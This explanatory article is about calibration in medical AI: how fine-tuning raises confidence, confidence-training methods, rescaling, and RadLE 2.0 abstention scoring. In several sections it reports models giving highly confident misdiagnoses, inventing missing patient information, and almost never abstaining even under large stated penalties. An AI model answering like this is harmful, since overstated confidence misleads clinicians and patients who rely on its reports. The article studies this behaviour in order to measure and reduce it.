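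Li and colleagues also gave the models relevant facts to read before they answered. The general-purpose Llama-3-8B rose from 71% to almost 89%, higher than either medical model scored without the facts. This is close to a best case, because the facts came from the same collection the researchers had used to write the statements, and a hospital's documents would seldom match its questions so well.

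### How fine-tuning on questions and answers can raise confidence

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on exam questions with their correct answers. The usual training target is cross-entropy loss. For a single multiple-choice question, it is

$$L = -\ln p$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. At 60% the loss is 0.51, at 90% it is 0.11, and at 99% it is 0.01. Training changes the model's weights to reduce the loss. A question the model already answers correctly still adds some loss until $p$ reaches 100%, so training keeps pushing the probability up.

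Medical question sets are small compared with the text used to build a language model, and developers often train on them several times. With enough passes, a model can memorize the wording of the questions. Once it gets nearly all of them right, training can reduce the loss further by widening the gaps between the raw scores of the answers.

Wider score gaps tend to carry over to questions the model hasn't seen. On a two-option question, for example, a gap of 1.64 gives the model 84% confidence in its choice. If training doubles every gap, this one grows to 3.28 and confidence rises to 96%. The model still chooses the same answer, so its accuracy is unchanged. UltraMedical's wider gaps fit this pattern, although Keng and Sun's averages come from different questions for each model.

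Somers and Kim make a related criticism of ordinary fine-tuning in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models for Uncertainty Quantification*. They argue that training raises the probability a model gives a statement each time the statement is repeated, even though repetition does not make it more likely to be correct. They propose updating the model's weights only when the model has not already learned an answer well enough.

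Cross-entropy loss does not lead to overconfidence by itself, however. Imagine a large group of new questions that look alike to the model, and suppose that answer A is correct for a share $q$ of them. If the model gives A a probability of $p$ each time, and the rest to answer B, its average loss is

$$-q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

The average loss is lowest when $p=q$. If A is correct 70% of the time, a model that gives it 70% has an average loss of 0.61, while one that gives it 95% has an average loss of 0.93. On new questions, calibration therefore lowers the loss, and confident errors raise it sharply. The problem arises when training repeats a small set of old questions, because each has a fixed answer and the model can become nearly certain of all of them without increasing its loss.

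Developers first train language models with the same kind of loss on far more text, and the resulting models can be reasonably well calibrated. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports an ECE of 9.5% for Llama-3-8B on medical entrance-exam questions before any fine-tuning.

Specialised models can be very well calibrated too. *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026) compares small domain-specific models with large general-purpose ones at finding inconsistencies in scan reports. The small models are BERT models, a type usually trained to classify text rather than write it. Those with at least six layers had ECEs of 0.027 to 0.033, while the general-purpose models ranged from 0.085 for Qwen3-32B to 0.185 for Gemma3-27B. However, a four-layer BERT model had an ECE of 0.165, so specialisation doesn't guarantee good calibration. Detecting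 one kind of error is also a much narrower task than answering any medical question, so the result is weak evidence about medical chatbots.

A developer can guard against overconfidence by holding some questions out of fine-tuning and ending the training when the loss on them starts to rise. Watching only accuracy on those questions is not enough, because a model can become more confident without changing any of its answers.

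Training a model to predict answer letters affects its internal probabilities, but the confidence it expresses in words can change for a different reason. Exam questions almost always come with a definite answer. If few training examples include "I don't know" or "this needs a scan to confirm", fine-tuning makes such phrases less likely. This may be one reason medical models rarely abstained in a radiology test.

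This explanation is plausible, but none of the comparisons of medical and general-purpose models tests it. To test it, researchers would have to fine-tune the same model several times, changing only the number of passes or the share of examples that express uncertainty.

### Does medical fine-tuning improve accuracy?

Greater accuracy would reduce overconfidence if confidence stayed the same, but the best-controlled evidence suggests that the gains in accuracy from medical training are small. In *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2025), Jeong, Mani and colleagues extended their 2024 comparison, testing each of ten medical language models and two medical image models against the general-purpose model it came from. Developers had further trained most of the medical models on biomedical articles, and some on exam questions or clinical guidelines.

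Jeong and colleagues chose the best prompt for each model separately, because a prompt that works well for one model can work badly for another. On questions about clinical notes, with three worked examples in the prompt, the medical models were significantly better in 26.7% of comparisons, significantly worse in 56.7%, and tied in the rest. The researchers then fine-tuned each medical model and its general-purpose counterpart on the training questions for each test. After fine-tuning, the medical language models did better than the general-purpose ones on questions of medical knowledge, but by only 1.6% on average, and they had no consistent advantage on clinical notes. The medical image models showed little or no improvement.

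Earlier claims of larger gains were often based on weaker comparisons. Jeong and colleagues reviewed the nine papers that introduced these medical models. Only six compared the new model with the general-purpose model it was built from, and none tested whether the difference could be due to chance.

Another comparison from 2024 used cases that the models were less likely to have seen in training. Dorfner, Dada and colleagues (2024), in *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem Not to Be Superior to Generalist Models*, tested models on diagnostic cases from two medical journals. These are some of the results for 347 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*:

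| Medical model | Right answers | General-purpose model | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 74.1% | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 74.6% |
| Med42-70B | 56.5% | Llama-2-70B-chat | 43.5% |
| JSL-MedMNX-7B | 46.7% | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 46.4% |
| BioMistral-7B | 37.2% | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 46.4% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 30.0% | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 64.3% |

Med42-70B did much better than its general-purpose counterpart, so medical fine-tuning can help. OpenBioLLM-70B, the medical model from the 2025 benchmark, performed about as well as the general-purpose model it was based on. This supports the view that its lower accuracy in that benchmark could have been due to chance.

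The worst result in the table comes from an unfair comparison. According to Jeong and colleagues, OpenBioLLM-8B's developers started from plain Llama-3-8B, but Dorfner and colleagues compared it with the version that Meta had also trained to follow instructions. Much of the 34-point gap could come from that extra training. Some scores are also low because the models didn't answer in a usable form. Meditron-7B scored 4.9% on these cases, far below chance, even though it did well on Li and colleagues' true-or-false statements.

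Dorfner and colleagues also gave the models long fictional patient records and asked about information the records did not contain. OpenBioLLM-70B was worse than Llama-3-70B-Instruct at recognising that the information was missing. This result is more relevant to overconfidence than the similar scores on journal cases, because when a model invents a missing result, the reader has no reason to check it.

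Yan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *What Does Neuro Mean to Cardio?*, found that fine-tuning a model on one medical specialty did not necessarily give the best results in that specialty. They used more than 24,000 exam questions sorted by specialty, fine-tuned eight models on one specialty at a time, and tested them on six specialties. If fine-tuning worked by adding medical knowledge, cardiology questions should have helped most with cardiology, but in one case neurology questions did. The test sets had only 74 to 102 distinct questions per specialty, so the exact rankings are uncertain.

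Yan and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on any one specialty made the models more likely to produce clinical terms from all the specialties. They concluded that most of the improvement came from a general shift towards medicine, and little from new specialist knowledge. Such a shift could also affect confidence, since it makes medical-sounding text more likely whether or not it is correct. UltraMedical treats ordinary words in clinical notes as jargon, which looks like a similar effect.

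Medical models may be more useful for writing than for answering exam questions. *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Models in Healthcare* (2026) reports that ChatDoctor, a medical model, did better at summarising clinical notes, while general-purpose models such as Grok 3 Mini were more accurate on structured questions. But ChatDoctor is built on an early Llama model, and the study compared it with newer models from several companies, so the results can't isolate the effect of medical training. The summary scores measure how closely each summary matches a reference summary in wording or meaning. A summary can score well on both and still contain a dangerous error, such as the wrong dose.

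Medical models' advantage in writing is also inconsistent. Dorfner and colleagues asked models to summarise patients' current problems from clinical notes. On a measure of word overlap with reference summaries, OpenBioLLM-70B scored 12.1, while Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the model it was built on, scored 25.4.

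## Training a model to state how sure it is

Unlike medical fine-tuning, confidence training needs a measure of how sure the model should have been about each answer. Some researchers estimate this in advance by asking the model each question many times. Others let the model state any confidence level and reward it when that level turns out to be justified.

### The GPT-4.1-mini experiment

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) report the most detailed test of the first approach in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini, a small general-purpose model from OpenAI, to give a confidence between 0 and 1 with each answer. The training questions came from MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) and TriviaQA (general knowledge).

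To make a training target, the researchers asked the model the same question ten times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary. The consistency score, $s$, is the share of answers that match the most common one. If six of the ten agree, $s$ is 0.6.

Consistency is a poor target by itself, because a model can repeat the same mistake. The researchers therefore looked up how often the model was right on all the questions with the same consistency score. In their example from MMLU-Pro, questions on which eight answers in ten agreed had an accuracy of only 35%. The target confidence was

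$$\hat{c} = a(s) + \varepsilon$$

where $a(s)$ is the accuracy at that level of consistency and $\varepsilon$ is a random number between −0.05 and 0.05. The random part discourages the model from learning a handful of round numbers. On trivia questions, the model trained with it used 81 different confidence values, compared with 12 for a model trained without it, although calibration and discrimination were about the same.

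Each training example paired a question with the model's most common answer and the target confidence. Asking the model each question repeatedly takes a lot of compute, but this happens only during training. Afterwards, the model states its confidence in a single reply.

The table gives the results for a version trained on all three collections. This version was not trained on the question sets in the last three rows. MetaMedQA contains 1,373 medical exam questions, TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions, and LegalBench tests legal reasoning.

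| Test questions | Right answers before | After | ECE before | After | AUROC before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 30% | 33% | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| GSM8K | 21% | 20% | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| TriviaQA | 49% | 48% | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| TruthfulQA | 81% | 78% | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| MetaMedQA | 69% | 68% | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| LegalBench | 58% | 62% | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

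The improvement on new questions from the training collections is very large, but it would be smaller in ordinary use. The researchers removed many of the questions on which all ten answers agreed, so the training and test sets contained a larger share of hard questions. The model's most common answer was right on 54% of all MMLU-Pro questions but on only 31% of those in the test set. A model that starts out stating 90% confidence on nearly everything will look far more overconfident on the harder set.

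Accuracy barely changed, as expected, because the training examples repeat the model's own answers, including the wrong ones. The rise in AUROC therefore comes from better confidence estimates, not better answers. The one exception was a version trained only on trivia, whose accuracy on the arithmetic problems fell from 21% to 6%, so narrow confidence training can damage a model's other abilities.

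### How far the gain carried over

The improvement was much smaller on the medical benchmark MetaMedQA, where ECE fell from 0.23 to 0.18 and AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.75. Even there, the subject was not wholly unfamiliar, since MMLU-Pro includes questions on health.

Calibration got worse on TruthfulQA. A likely reason is the weighting towards hard questions. A model trained mostly on questions it gets wrong may learn to state low confidence in general, and would then be underconfident on a test where it is right about 80% of the time. Steyvers and colleagues repeated the experiment with Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, and its ECE on TruthfulQA also rose, from 0.08 to 0.18.

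The gain also failed to carry over from one way of expressing confidence to another. In a second task, the model saw two questions and had to pick the one it was more likely to answer correctly. After training on this comparison task alone, GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence on MetaMedQA was slightly worse than before any training, with an ECE of 0.27 and an AUROC of 0.69. Training on stated confidence did not reliably improve the comparisons either, although both tasks seem to need the same knowledge.

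Training on both tasks together worked better than training on either alone. GPT-4.1-mini's ECE on MetaMedQA fell to 0.15 and its AUROC rose to 0.79. Llama-3.1-70B improved more, with its ECE falling from 0.27 to 0.05 and its AUROC rising from 0.54 to 0.75. However, Llama became worse at comparing questions than a version trained only on comparisons. A developer who wants a ranked list of cases for review should therefore test the ranking directly, because a model that gives good confidence percentages may still rank cases poorly.

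The increase from 0.71 to 0.79 is useful but small for someone looking for errors. GPT-4.1-mini gets about 32 of every 100 MetaMedQA questions wrong. If confidence scores roughly follow a bell curve, a clinician who checked the 30 least confident answers out of 100 would find about 16 of the errors before training and about 18 after it. Checking 30 answers at random would find about 10.

### Betting on the answer

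The second approach, reinforcement learning, needs no target confidence. The model answers a question and states a confidence $c$, and software checks the answer and pays a reward:

$$R = \begin{cases} \ln c & \text{if the answer is right} \\ \ln(1-c) & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

Training then makes outputs that earn higher rewards more likely. Stangel and colleagues, who proposed this reward for language models, describe it as a betting game. All the rewards are negative, so the model does best by losing as little as possible. At 95% confidence, it loses 0.05 if right and 3.00 if wrong. At 70%, it loses 0.36 if right and 1.20 if wrong.

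Suppose the model's real chance of being right on a certain kind of question is $p$. Its average reward for stating $c$ is

$$E(c) = p\ln c + (1-p)\ln(1-c)$$

To find the best $c$, set the slope to zero:

$$\frac{dE}{dc} = \frac{p}{c} - \frac{1-p}{1-c} = 0$$

Multiplying out gives $p(1-c) = (1-p)c$, so $c = p$. This is a maximum because the second derivative is negative everywhere. The model's expected reward is therefore highest when it states its real chance of being right.

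A simpler scheme without the logarithm might add $c$ to the reward for a right answer and subtract $c$ for a wrong one. Its average reward is $(2p-1)c$, which keeps growing with $c$ whenever $p$ is above one half. The table compares the two schemes for a model with a 70% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Average logarithmic reward | Average simple reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.69 | 0.20 |
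| 70% | −0.61 | 0.28 |
| 95% | −0.93 | 0.38 |
| 99% | −1.39 | 0.40 |

The simple scheme would teach the model to claim near certainty, whereas the logarithmic scheme penalizes overconfidence heavily. A wrong answer at 100% confidence would receive an infinite penalty, so in practice researchers keep the confidence slightly above 0 and slightly below 1.

The logarithmic reward also favours discrimination, provided the model can tell easy questions from hard ones. For example, a model might be right on 95% of one half of the questions and 45% of the other half, or 70% overall. If it states 70% every time, it is perfectly calibrated and its average reward is −0.61, but stating 95% on the first half and 45% on the second raises the average to −0.44.

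The formula is the cross-entropy loss from ordinary fine-tuning with the sign reversed, except that the number describes the answer the model gave rather than the correct answer in the training data. It heavily penalizes a mistake the model repeats confidently, whereas the consistency method would give that question the same target as any other on which the ten answers agreed.

### A clinical decision agent

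*Language Agents for Hypothesis-Driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) used the betting reward in a system that diagnoses patients with abdominal pain. A hypothesis agent names the most likely disease and rates its confidence from 0 to 10. A decision agent reads this and either orders another test or gives a final diagnosis. Both agents run on the same small language model, so training one also changes the other.

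The researchers rotated through three training objectives. They taught the hypothesis agent the correct diagnoses, rewarded it for calibrated confidence, and rewarded the decision agent for reaching a correct diagnosis with cheap tests. The data came from the records of 2,400 patients with appendicitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel) or pancreatitis.

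Training lowered the hypothesis agent's ECE from 0.069 to 0.037 and raised its accuracy from 75.7% to 81.9%. Final diagnosis accuracy, averaged over the four diseases, rose from 64.5% to 81.3%, and the average cost of tests per patient fell from $1,522 to $1,296.

These are good results, but only some of them can be attributed to the betting reward. The untrained model was already well calibrated, and part of the fall in ECE could come from the model's higher accuracy. The researchers also trained a version without the hypothesis agent, and its average accuracy was about four points lower than that of a comparable version with the agent. But removing the agent removes both the diagnostic hypothesis and the confidence, so the comparison does not show what calibrated confidence adds. They also report no AUROC, which would measure the discrimination the decision agent needs to choose when to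 stop testing.

The bigger reservation is that every patient in the data had one of the four diseases listed in the prompt. "80% appendicitis" therefore means an 80% chance of appendicitis, given that the patient has one of the four. A patient with a kidney stone would still get one of those diagnoses, and the training didn't teach the system to lower its confidence in such a case.

### Stated confidence on medical images

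Models that read images can be confident for the wrong reason, because they may answer from the wording of the question and the options and hardly use the scan. In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) designed their training to address this problem.

The model answered each question in four versions, ten times per version. The image was either the original or a plain black rectangle, and the answer options were either the original list or a reshuffled one with different wrong answers. The share of right answers for each version became the target confidence for that version. If accuracy drops from 80% to 30% when the image is blacked out, the model should learn to lower its confidence by 50 points.

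The main part of the training penalty is the Brier score, the squared difference between confidence and outcome. If the chance of being right is $p$, the average penalty for stating $c$ is

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2$$

Its slope is $2c - 2p$, so it is again lowest at $c = p$. Unlike the logarithmic penalty, it cannot exceed 1, so a single confident mistake counts for less. Three further terms discourage extreme confidence, make confidence follow accuracy across the four versions, and keep the model's answers close to those it gave before training.

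The researchers trained the medical model MedGemma-4B and the general-purpose model Qwen2-VL-7B on 4,000 questions from the OmniMedVQA collection. They tested both models on new questions from that collection and on questions from two other collections, PMC-VQA and the much harder MedXpertQA.

| Model | Test questions | ECE before | After | AUROC before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | OmniMedVQA (training collection) | 0.146 | 0.184 | 0.628 | 0.926 |
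| MedGemma-4B | PMC-VQA | 0.445 | 0.097 | 0.533 | 0.640 |
| MedGemma-4B | MedXpertQA | 0.656 | 0.184 | 0.486 | 0.514 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | OmniMedVQA (training collection) | 0.381 | 0.136 | 0.567 | 0.884 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | PMC-VQA | 0.504 | 0.058 | 0.517 | 0.703 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | MedXpertQA | 0.790 | 0.314 | 0.501 | 0.487 |

The two highest AUROCs, 0.926 and 0.884, come from questions like those in the training set. When the researchers trained MedGemma on PMC-VQA instead, its AUROC on OmniMedVQA was 0.728. On MedXpertQA, the models got only about a fifth of the questions right, and their confidence was no better than chance at identifying the errors.

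Calibration carried over better than discrimination did. The trained models stated lower confidence on the harder collections, bringing it closer to their actual accuracy. Senoglu and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a system that shows its answer only when its confidence is at least 6 out of 10. On MedXpertQA, MedGemma would have shown 76 wrong answers per 100 patients before training and 25 after it. But because discrimination was at chance level, the answers still shown were probably wrong about as often as those withheld, roughly three times in four.

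Without the term that keeps the answers stable, MedGemma's accuracy on PMC-VQA was 15 points lower, and Qwen2-VL-7B failed to give its confidence in the requested format in about 22% of its replies.

Another remedy is to train a model to output probabilities instead of stating its confidence in text. Tang and Chen (2026), in *OmniMed-Jev*, trained a medical model to assign a probability to every option on a list supplied with the question, such as possible diagnoses or cell counts. They trained another version of the same model on the same images to write out its answers. The model that output probabilities had up to ten times lower calibration error, and its answers were about as good, except in counting cells. It also had an extra trained component and received more feedback per image, so the output format may not be the only reason for the improvement. The method also needs a list of options,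 which a free-text question does not provide.

### Why rescaling does not help find errors

MedGemma's ECE on its training collection rose even though its AUROC also rose sharply, to 0.926. The mean confidence on right and wrong answers implies that the trained model stated about 64% confidence on average and was right about 80% of the time. It had become underconfident, which is easy to correct by raising all its scores.

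Such a repair is called rescaling, and Platt scaling is one form of it. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at each of three levels of confidence:

| Stated confidence | Right answers | Rescaled confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40% | 40% |
| 95% | 60% | 60% |
| 99% | 80% | 80% |

Rescaling lowers the ECE from 0.35 to zero. AUROC stays at 0.69 because it depends only on the order of the answers, which rescaling doesn't change. A clinician with time to check 100 of the 300 answers would pick the same 100 either way. But the clinician would know better what to expect from those answers after rescaling, since a label of 40% is a much better warning than one of 90%.

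*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* shows the same thing with real models. On open-ended questions pooled from three image collections, Platt scaling cut the average ECE of stated confidence from 0.419 to 0.042 for models with 7 to 8 billion weights. The AUROC of Qwen3-VL-8B, one of these models, stayed at 0.710.

Rescaling also accounted for part of the success with GPT-4.1-mini. Steyvers and colleagues trained another version on the raw consistency scores, without the step that converts them to accuracy. On MMLU-Pro its ECE was 0.31, compared with 0.05 for the version with the conversion, while the AUROCs were similar (0.65 and 0.68). The conversion therefore improved only the calibration. The better discrimination came from the consistency scores, which contained information missing from the model's original stated confidence.

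Improving discrimination takes new information of this kind. The hallucination-aware method in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* gets it by altering the image slightly, in a way that should not affect the diagnosis. The model answers ten times with the original image and ten times with the altered one. From the meanings of these answers, software computes a hallucination score $h$, which is higher when the answers seem poorly grounded in the image. The new confidence is

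$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(ac+bh+d)}}$$

where $c$ is the original confidence and $a$, $b$ and $d$ are constants fitted to questions with known answers. In the fits, $b$ always came out zero or negative, so a high hallucination score never raised confidence. Two answers stated at 95% can now end up far apart, which no rescaling of $c$ alone could achieve.

On open-ended questions, the method raised the AUROC of stated confidence by about 10 points on average across eight models. InternVL3-8B, for example, rose from 0.614 to 0.742. On closed-ended questions it made little difference, and LLaVA-NeXT-7B got slightly worse. The language model needs no retraining, and 100 to 200 marked questions are enough to fit the constants. However, every new question requires twenty additional answers.

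### ConfiDx and missing evidence

All these methods train or adjust confidence in an answer. A clinician may also want to know whether the patient's notes contain enough evidence for any firm diagnosis. Doctors usually diagnose acute pancreatitis when at least two of three findings are present: typical pain, a high blood level of a pancreatic enzyme, and signs of it on a scan. If the notes mention only the pain, the diagnosis is uncertain, even if a model would guess it correctly nine times in ten.

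*Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* (2025) introduces ConfiDx, a model fine-tuned with diagnostic criteria. Its developers assembled annotated patient data with varying degrees of ambiguity. The model has to give a diagnosis and explain it, identify when the evidence is insufficient, and explain what makes the diagnosis uncertain.

Experts who used ConfiDx did 10.7% better at recognising uncertainty than experts working alone, and 26% better at explaining it. A clinician who reads "no enzyme result in the notes" can order a blood test, whereas "65% confident" is only a reason for caution. However, a model that recognises incomplete evidence is not necessarily calibrated, because it could flag every incomplete record correctly and still be overconfident about the complete ones.

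ConfiDx combines the two kinds of fine-tuning, because it is trained on medical material and trained to express uncertainty. Its results therefore do not support the claim that medical content alone reduces overconfidence.

### Limits outside the exam room

Most of these methods need answers that software can mark as right or wrong. This is simple for a multiple-choice question but much harder for a treatment plan with the right drug at the wrong dose. Even short trivia answers required extra work in the GPT-4.1-mini experiment, where a second model had to decide which of the ten answers meant the same thing. Senoglu and colleagues acknowledge that partly correct answers make calibration fundamentally harder and that their work does not address this problem.

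A model's stated confidence can also become wrong when the patient population changes, even if the model processes each case as before. Suppose half the patients with a certain kind of pain at a hospital have appendicitis, and a particular finding raises the chance to 80%. The finding multiplies the odds by four, from 1:1 to 4:1. In a general practice where only 10% of such patients have appendicitis, the same finding moves the odds from 1:9 to 4:9, a chance of 31%. A model that learned from the hospital's patients and still states 80% would be overconfident by 49 percentage points. Rescaling the model's confidence on local cases can correct some of this, but someone has to collect those cases and establish the right diagnoses.

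The image results suggest that discrimination also worsens when the material changes. But these results come from new question sets, so they provide little direct evidence about a new hospital or a different patient population.

A model can also be calibrated on average and badly wrong about one group. Suppose it states 80% confidence for each of 1,000 patients:

| Group | Patients | Right answers | Stated confidence |
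|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 800 | 85% | 80% |
| Minority | 200 | 60% | 80% |
| All | 1,000 | 80% | 80% |

The overall ECE is zero, but the model is overconfident by 20 points for the minority. The betting reward gives it only a weak incentive to correct this, and the incentive is weaker for smaller groups. Stating 85% for the majority and 60% for the minority would raise its average reward from −0.50 to −0.47, and the model could do this only if something in the records distinguished the two groups.

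Developers can find such failures by calculating ECE and AUROC separately for each patient group, with enough patients in each to give reliable figures. Senoglu and colleagues warn that calibration may vary between patient populations, but they compare sets of questions rather than groups of patients.

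## A radiology test in which models could say they did not know

Most exam-style tests require a model to answer every question, even if it can rate its confidence accurately. In RadLE 2.0, a 2026 radiology benchmark, models rated their confidence from 0 to 4 and could also answer "I don't know". The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India gave 200 cases to 16 models and compared their results with those of a panel of radiologists. According to The Decoder, the radiologists scored 988.7 of a possible 2,000 points, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

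### How the test scored an answer

The lab's first version of the test, from September 2025, had 50 cases and measured accuracy. Radiologists got 83% right, trainees 45%, and GPT-5, the best model at the time, 30%. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) describes how GPT-5 missed a case of appendicitis. Its reasoning went back and forth between two forms of intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another, then moved to Crohn disease and ended with intussusception. That answer scored zero, as "I don't know" would have. A test that counts only right answers encourages guessing, because some guesses are right.

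RadLE 2.0 changes the incentive by penalizing wrong answers given with high confidence. Each one loses 10 points, while a right answer given with high confidence earns 10 and "I don't know" scores zero. Someone who answered every case with high confidence would have to get about 75% of them right to match the radiologists' score, and about 69% to match Claude Fable 5's. These percentages only give a sense of scale, because the radiologists and the model did not have to answer every case with high confidence.

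Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy of the 16 models, close to that of the radiologists. But its confidence-weighted score was at least 230 points below theirs, as was every other model's. Gemini must have lost points on confident errors or given too low a confidence rating when it was right. Confident errors are probably the main reason, because The Decoder reports that several of the top commercial models made many highly confident misdiagnoses.

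### Why three different models led

Claude Fable 5 had the highest confidence-weighted score, and Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored highest on readiness to hand over, an index that combines how reliable a model's own answers are, how many cases it handles alone, and how well it refers uncertain cases to a specialist.

The leaders can differ even when the models know the same amount. Suppose, for example, that three models would each get 120 of the 200 cases right if they had to answer all of them. They differ only in how often they abstain, and they give every answer with full confidence.

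| Invented model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Points | Share of given answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 80 | 0 | 400 | 60% |
| B | 100 | 30 | 70 | 700 | 77% |
| C | 75 | 10 | 115 | 650 | 88% |

Model A gives the most right answers, B scores the most points, and C's answers are the most reliable. Whether B or C rates as readier to hand cases over to the radiologist depends on how much weight an index gives to coverage, the share of cases a model answers. C avoids 70 of its 80 potential errors by declining to answer and B avoids only 50, but C also leaves more than half the cases to the radiologist.

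The real models also differ in knowledge, but many behaved like model A. The CRASH Lab's researchers say several would have scored much better if they had abstained more often. Muse Spark 1.1 was more willing to abstain. Meta had recently cut the model's rate of invented answers nearly in half, because it now declines more often when it would otherwise be wrong.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, and models trained for medicine answered nearly every case instead of abstaining. They were often wrong, usually with medium or high confidence. This counts against the idea that medical fine-tuning teaches a model its limits, but it does not show that medical training caused the problem, since the other open-weight models behaved the same way.

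*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), the paper on the first version of the test, describes a deliberately "spectrum-biased" set of complex cases meant to separate novices from experts. If the lab chose the 200 new cases in the same way, the models would make fewer errors in routine work, and abstaining would help less often. The lab has announced a full paper with an analysis of costs and types of error.

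### When a model should abstain

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $\lambda$ points. If the model's chance of being right is $q$, its average score for answering is

$$q - \lambda(1-q) = (1+\lambda)q - \lambda$$

Answering beats abstaining only when this is above zero, which means

$$q > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 4$, one wrong answer cancels four right ones, so the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 80%.

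| Cost of a wrong answer ($\lambda$) | Answer only above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 100 | 99% |

The first row represents an ordinary exam, in which a wrong guess loses no points. RadLE 2.0 corresponds to the second row, at least for confident answers, because a wrong one loses as many points as a right one earns. That penalty is lenient for medicine. If a wrong answer lost four times as many points as a right one earned, model A in the invented example would score −2,000, B would score −200 and C would lead with 350.

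Equal gains and losses also encourage overconfidence, as the simple reward in the previous section does. A radiologist who was 60% sure would do best by claiming full confidence. The Decoder describes the penalty only for high confidence, so RadLE 2.0 may score the lower levels differently.

Abstaining isn't free in a clinic either, because someone has to take over the case. If each referral costs $k$ points, the threshold becomes

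$$q > \frac{\lambda-k}{1+\lambda}$$

When $\lambda = 4$, deducting half a point for each referral lowers the threshold from 80% to 70%. A hospital that is short of radiologists might reasonably accept a lower threshold than one with plenty, even if errors do the same harm in both.

The rule applies to the model's real chance of being right, which may be well below its stated confidence. A model that states 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time would clear the 80% threshold and lose half a point per answer on average. He, He and colleagues (2026) derive the same threshold in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* and point out that it describes an ideal model and does not guarantee how a trained one will behave.

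A hospital can allow for a model's overconfidence by testing it on cases with known answers and using the results to set a cut-off for stated confidence. This works only if the model's stated confidence tends to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones.

### Do models abstain when they should?

Telling a model about the penalty for wrong answers has little effect. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) gave 11 leading models school arithmetic problems, medical exam questions and hard science questions. They told the models that a wrong answer would lose them 1, 5, 25 or 100 points, allowed them to abstain, and asked them to score as high as they could. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, while more than 10% of their answers were wrong.

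At a penalty of 100 points, a model that answers everything and is wrong 10% of the time averages −9.1 points per question, whereas never answering would score zero. Models trained for step-by-step reasoning, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, did no better. Muse Spark 1.1's results on RadLE 2.0 suggest that some newer models abstain more usefully, though that is a different test.

Applying the penalty during training works better. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model on difficult mathematics problems with penalties of different sizes. Compared with no penalty, a penalty of 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% of all problems, but the model abstained on about 34%. They found the same trade-off on medical exam questions, including a set not used in training. In a separate experiment with logic puzzles, a penalty of 20 made the model abstain on every puzzle.

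One drawback is that each of these models has a single fixed threshold. He and colleagues trained a model to follow an accuracy target given in the prompt, so that a user could ask for 50% reliability on one task and 90% on another. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%, about nine points short of the highest target. The tests covered mathematics, general knowledge and science, so the shortfall in medicine could be larger or smaller.

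#### Missing information

A medical model should be more willing to abstain when a patient's notes leave out something important. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, tested this with multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a public set based on licensing exams, and AMBOSS, a private set. They used four versions of each question:

| Patient description | No option to abstain | Option to abstain |
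|---|---|---|
| Complete | Original question | Abstention added |
| Key details removed | Details removed | Details removed and abstention added |

GPT-4.1-mini chose which details to remove. This test is closer to a clinical problem than the earlier experiment, in which researchers removed the correct answer but left the patient description intact.

The researchers measured uncertainty with conformal prediction, which produces a set of plausible answers instead of one. In the simpler of their two versions, an option's score is 1 minus the probability the model gives that option. Using 30% of the questions, they chose a cut-off $\hat{q}$ so that about 90% of the correct answers scored at or below it. For each remaining question, the set contains every option that scores at or below $\hat{q}$.

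If the cut-off is 0.85, an option needs a probability of at least 15% to enter the set. A model that gives four options 70%, 18%, 8% and 4% has a set of two. If it gives one option 97%, the set has only that option. Larger sets indicate more uncertainty. The method aims to include the correct answer at least 90% of the time on average, but this does not mean that sets with one answer are right 90% of the time, because a confident error can also produce a set of one.

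Adding the option to abstain made most models more uncertain, though GPT-4.1 was among the exceptions. Removing key details had a much smaller effect. Larger models were not consistently better at abstaining, and neither worked examples nor instructions to reason step by step helped much.

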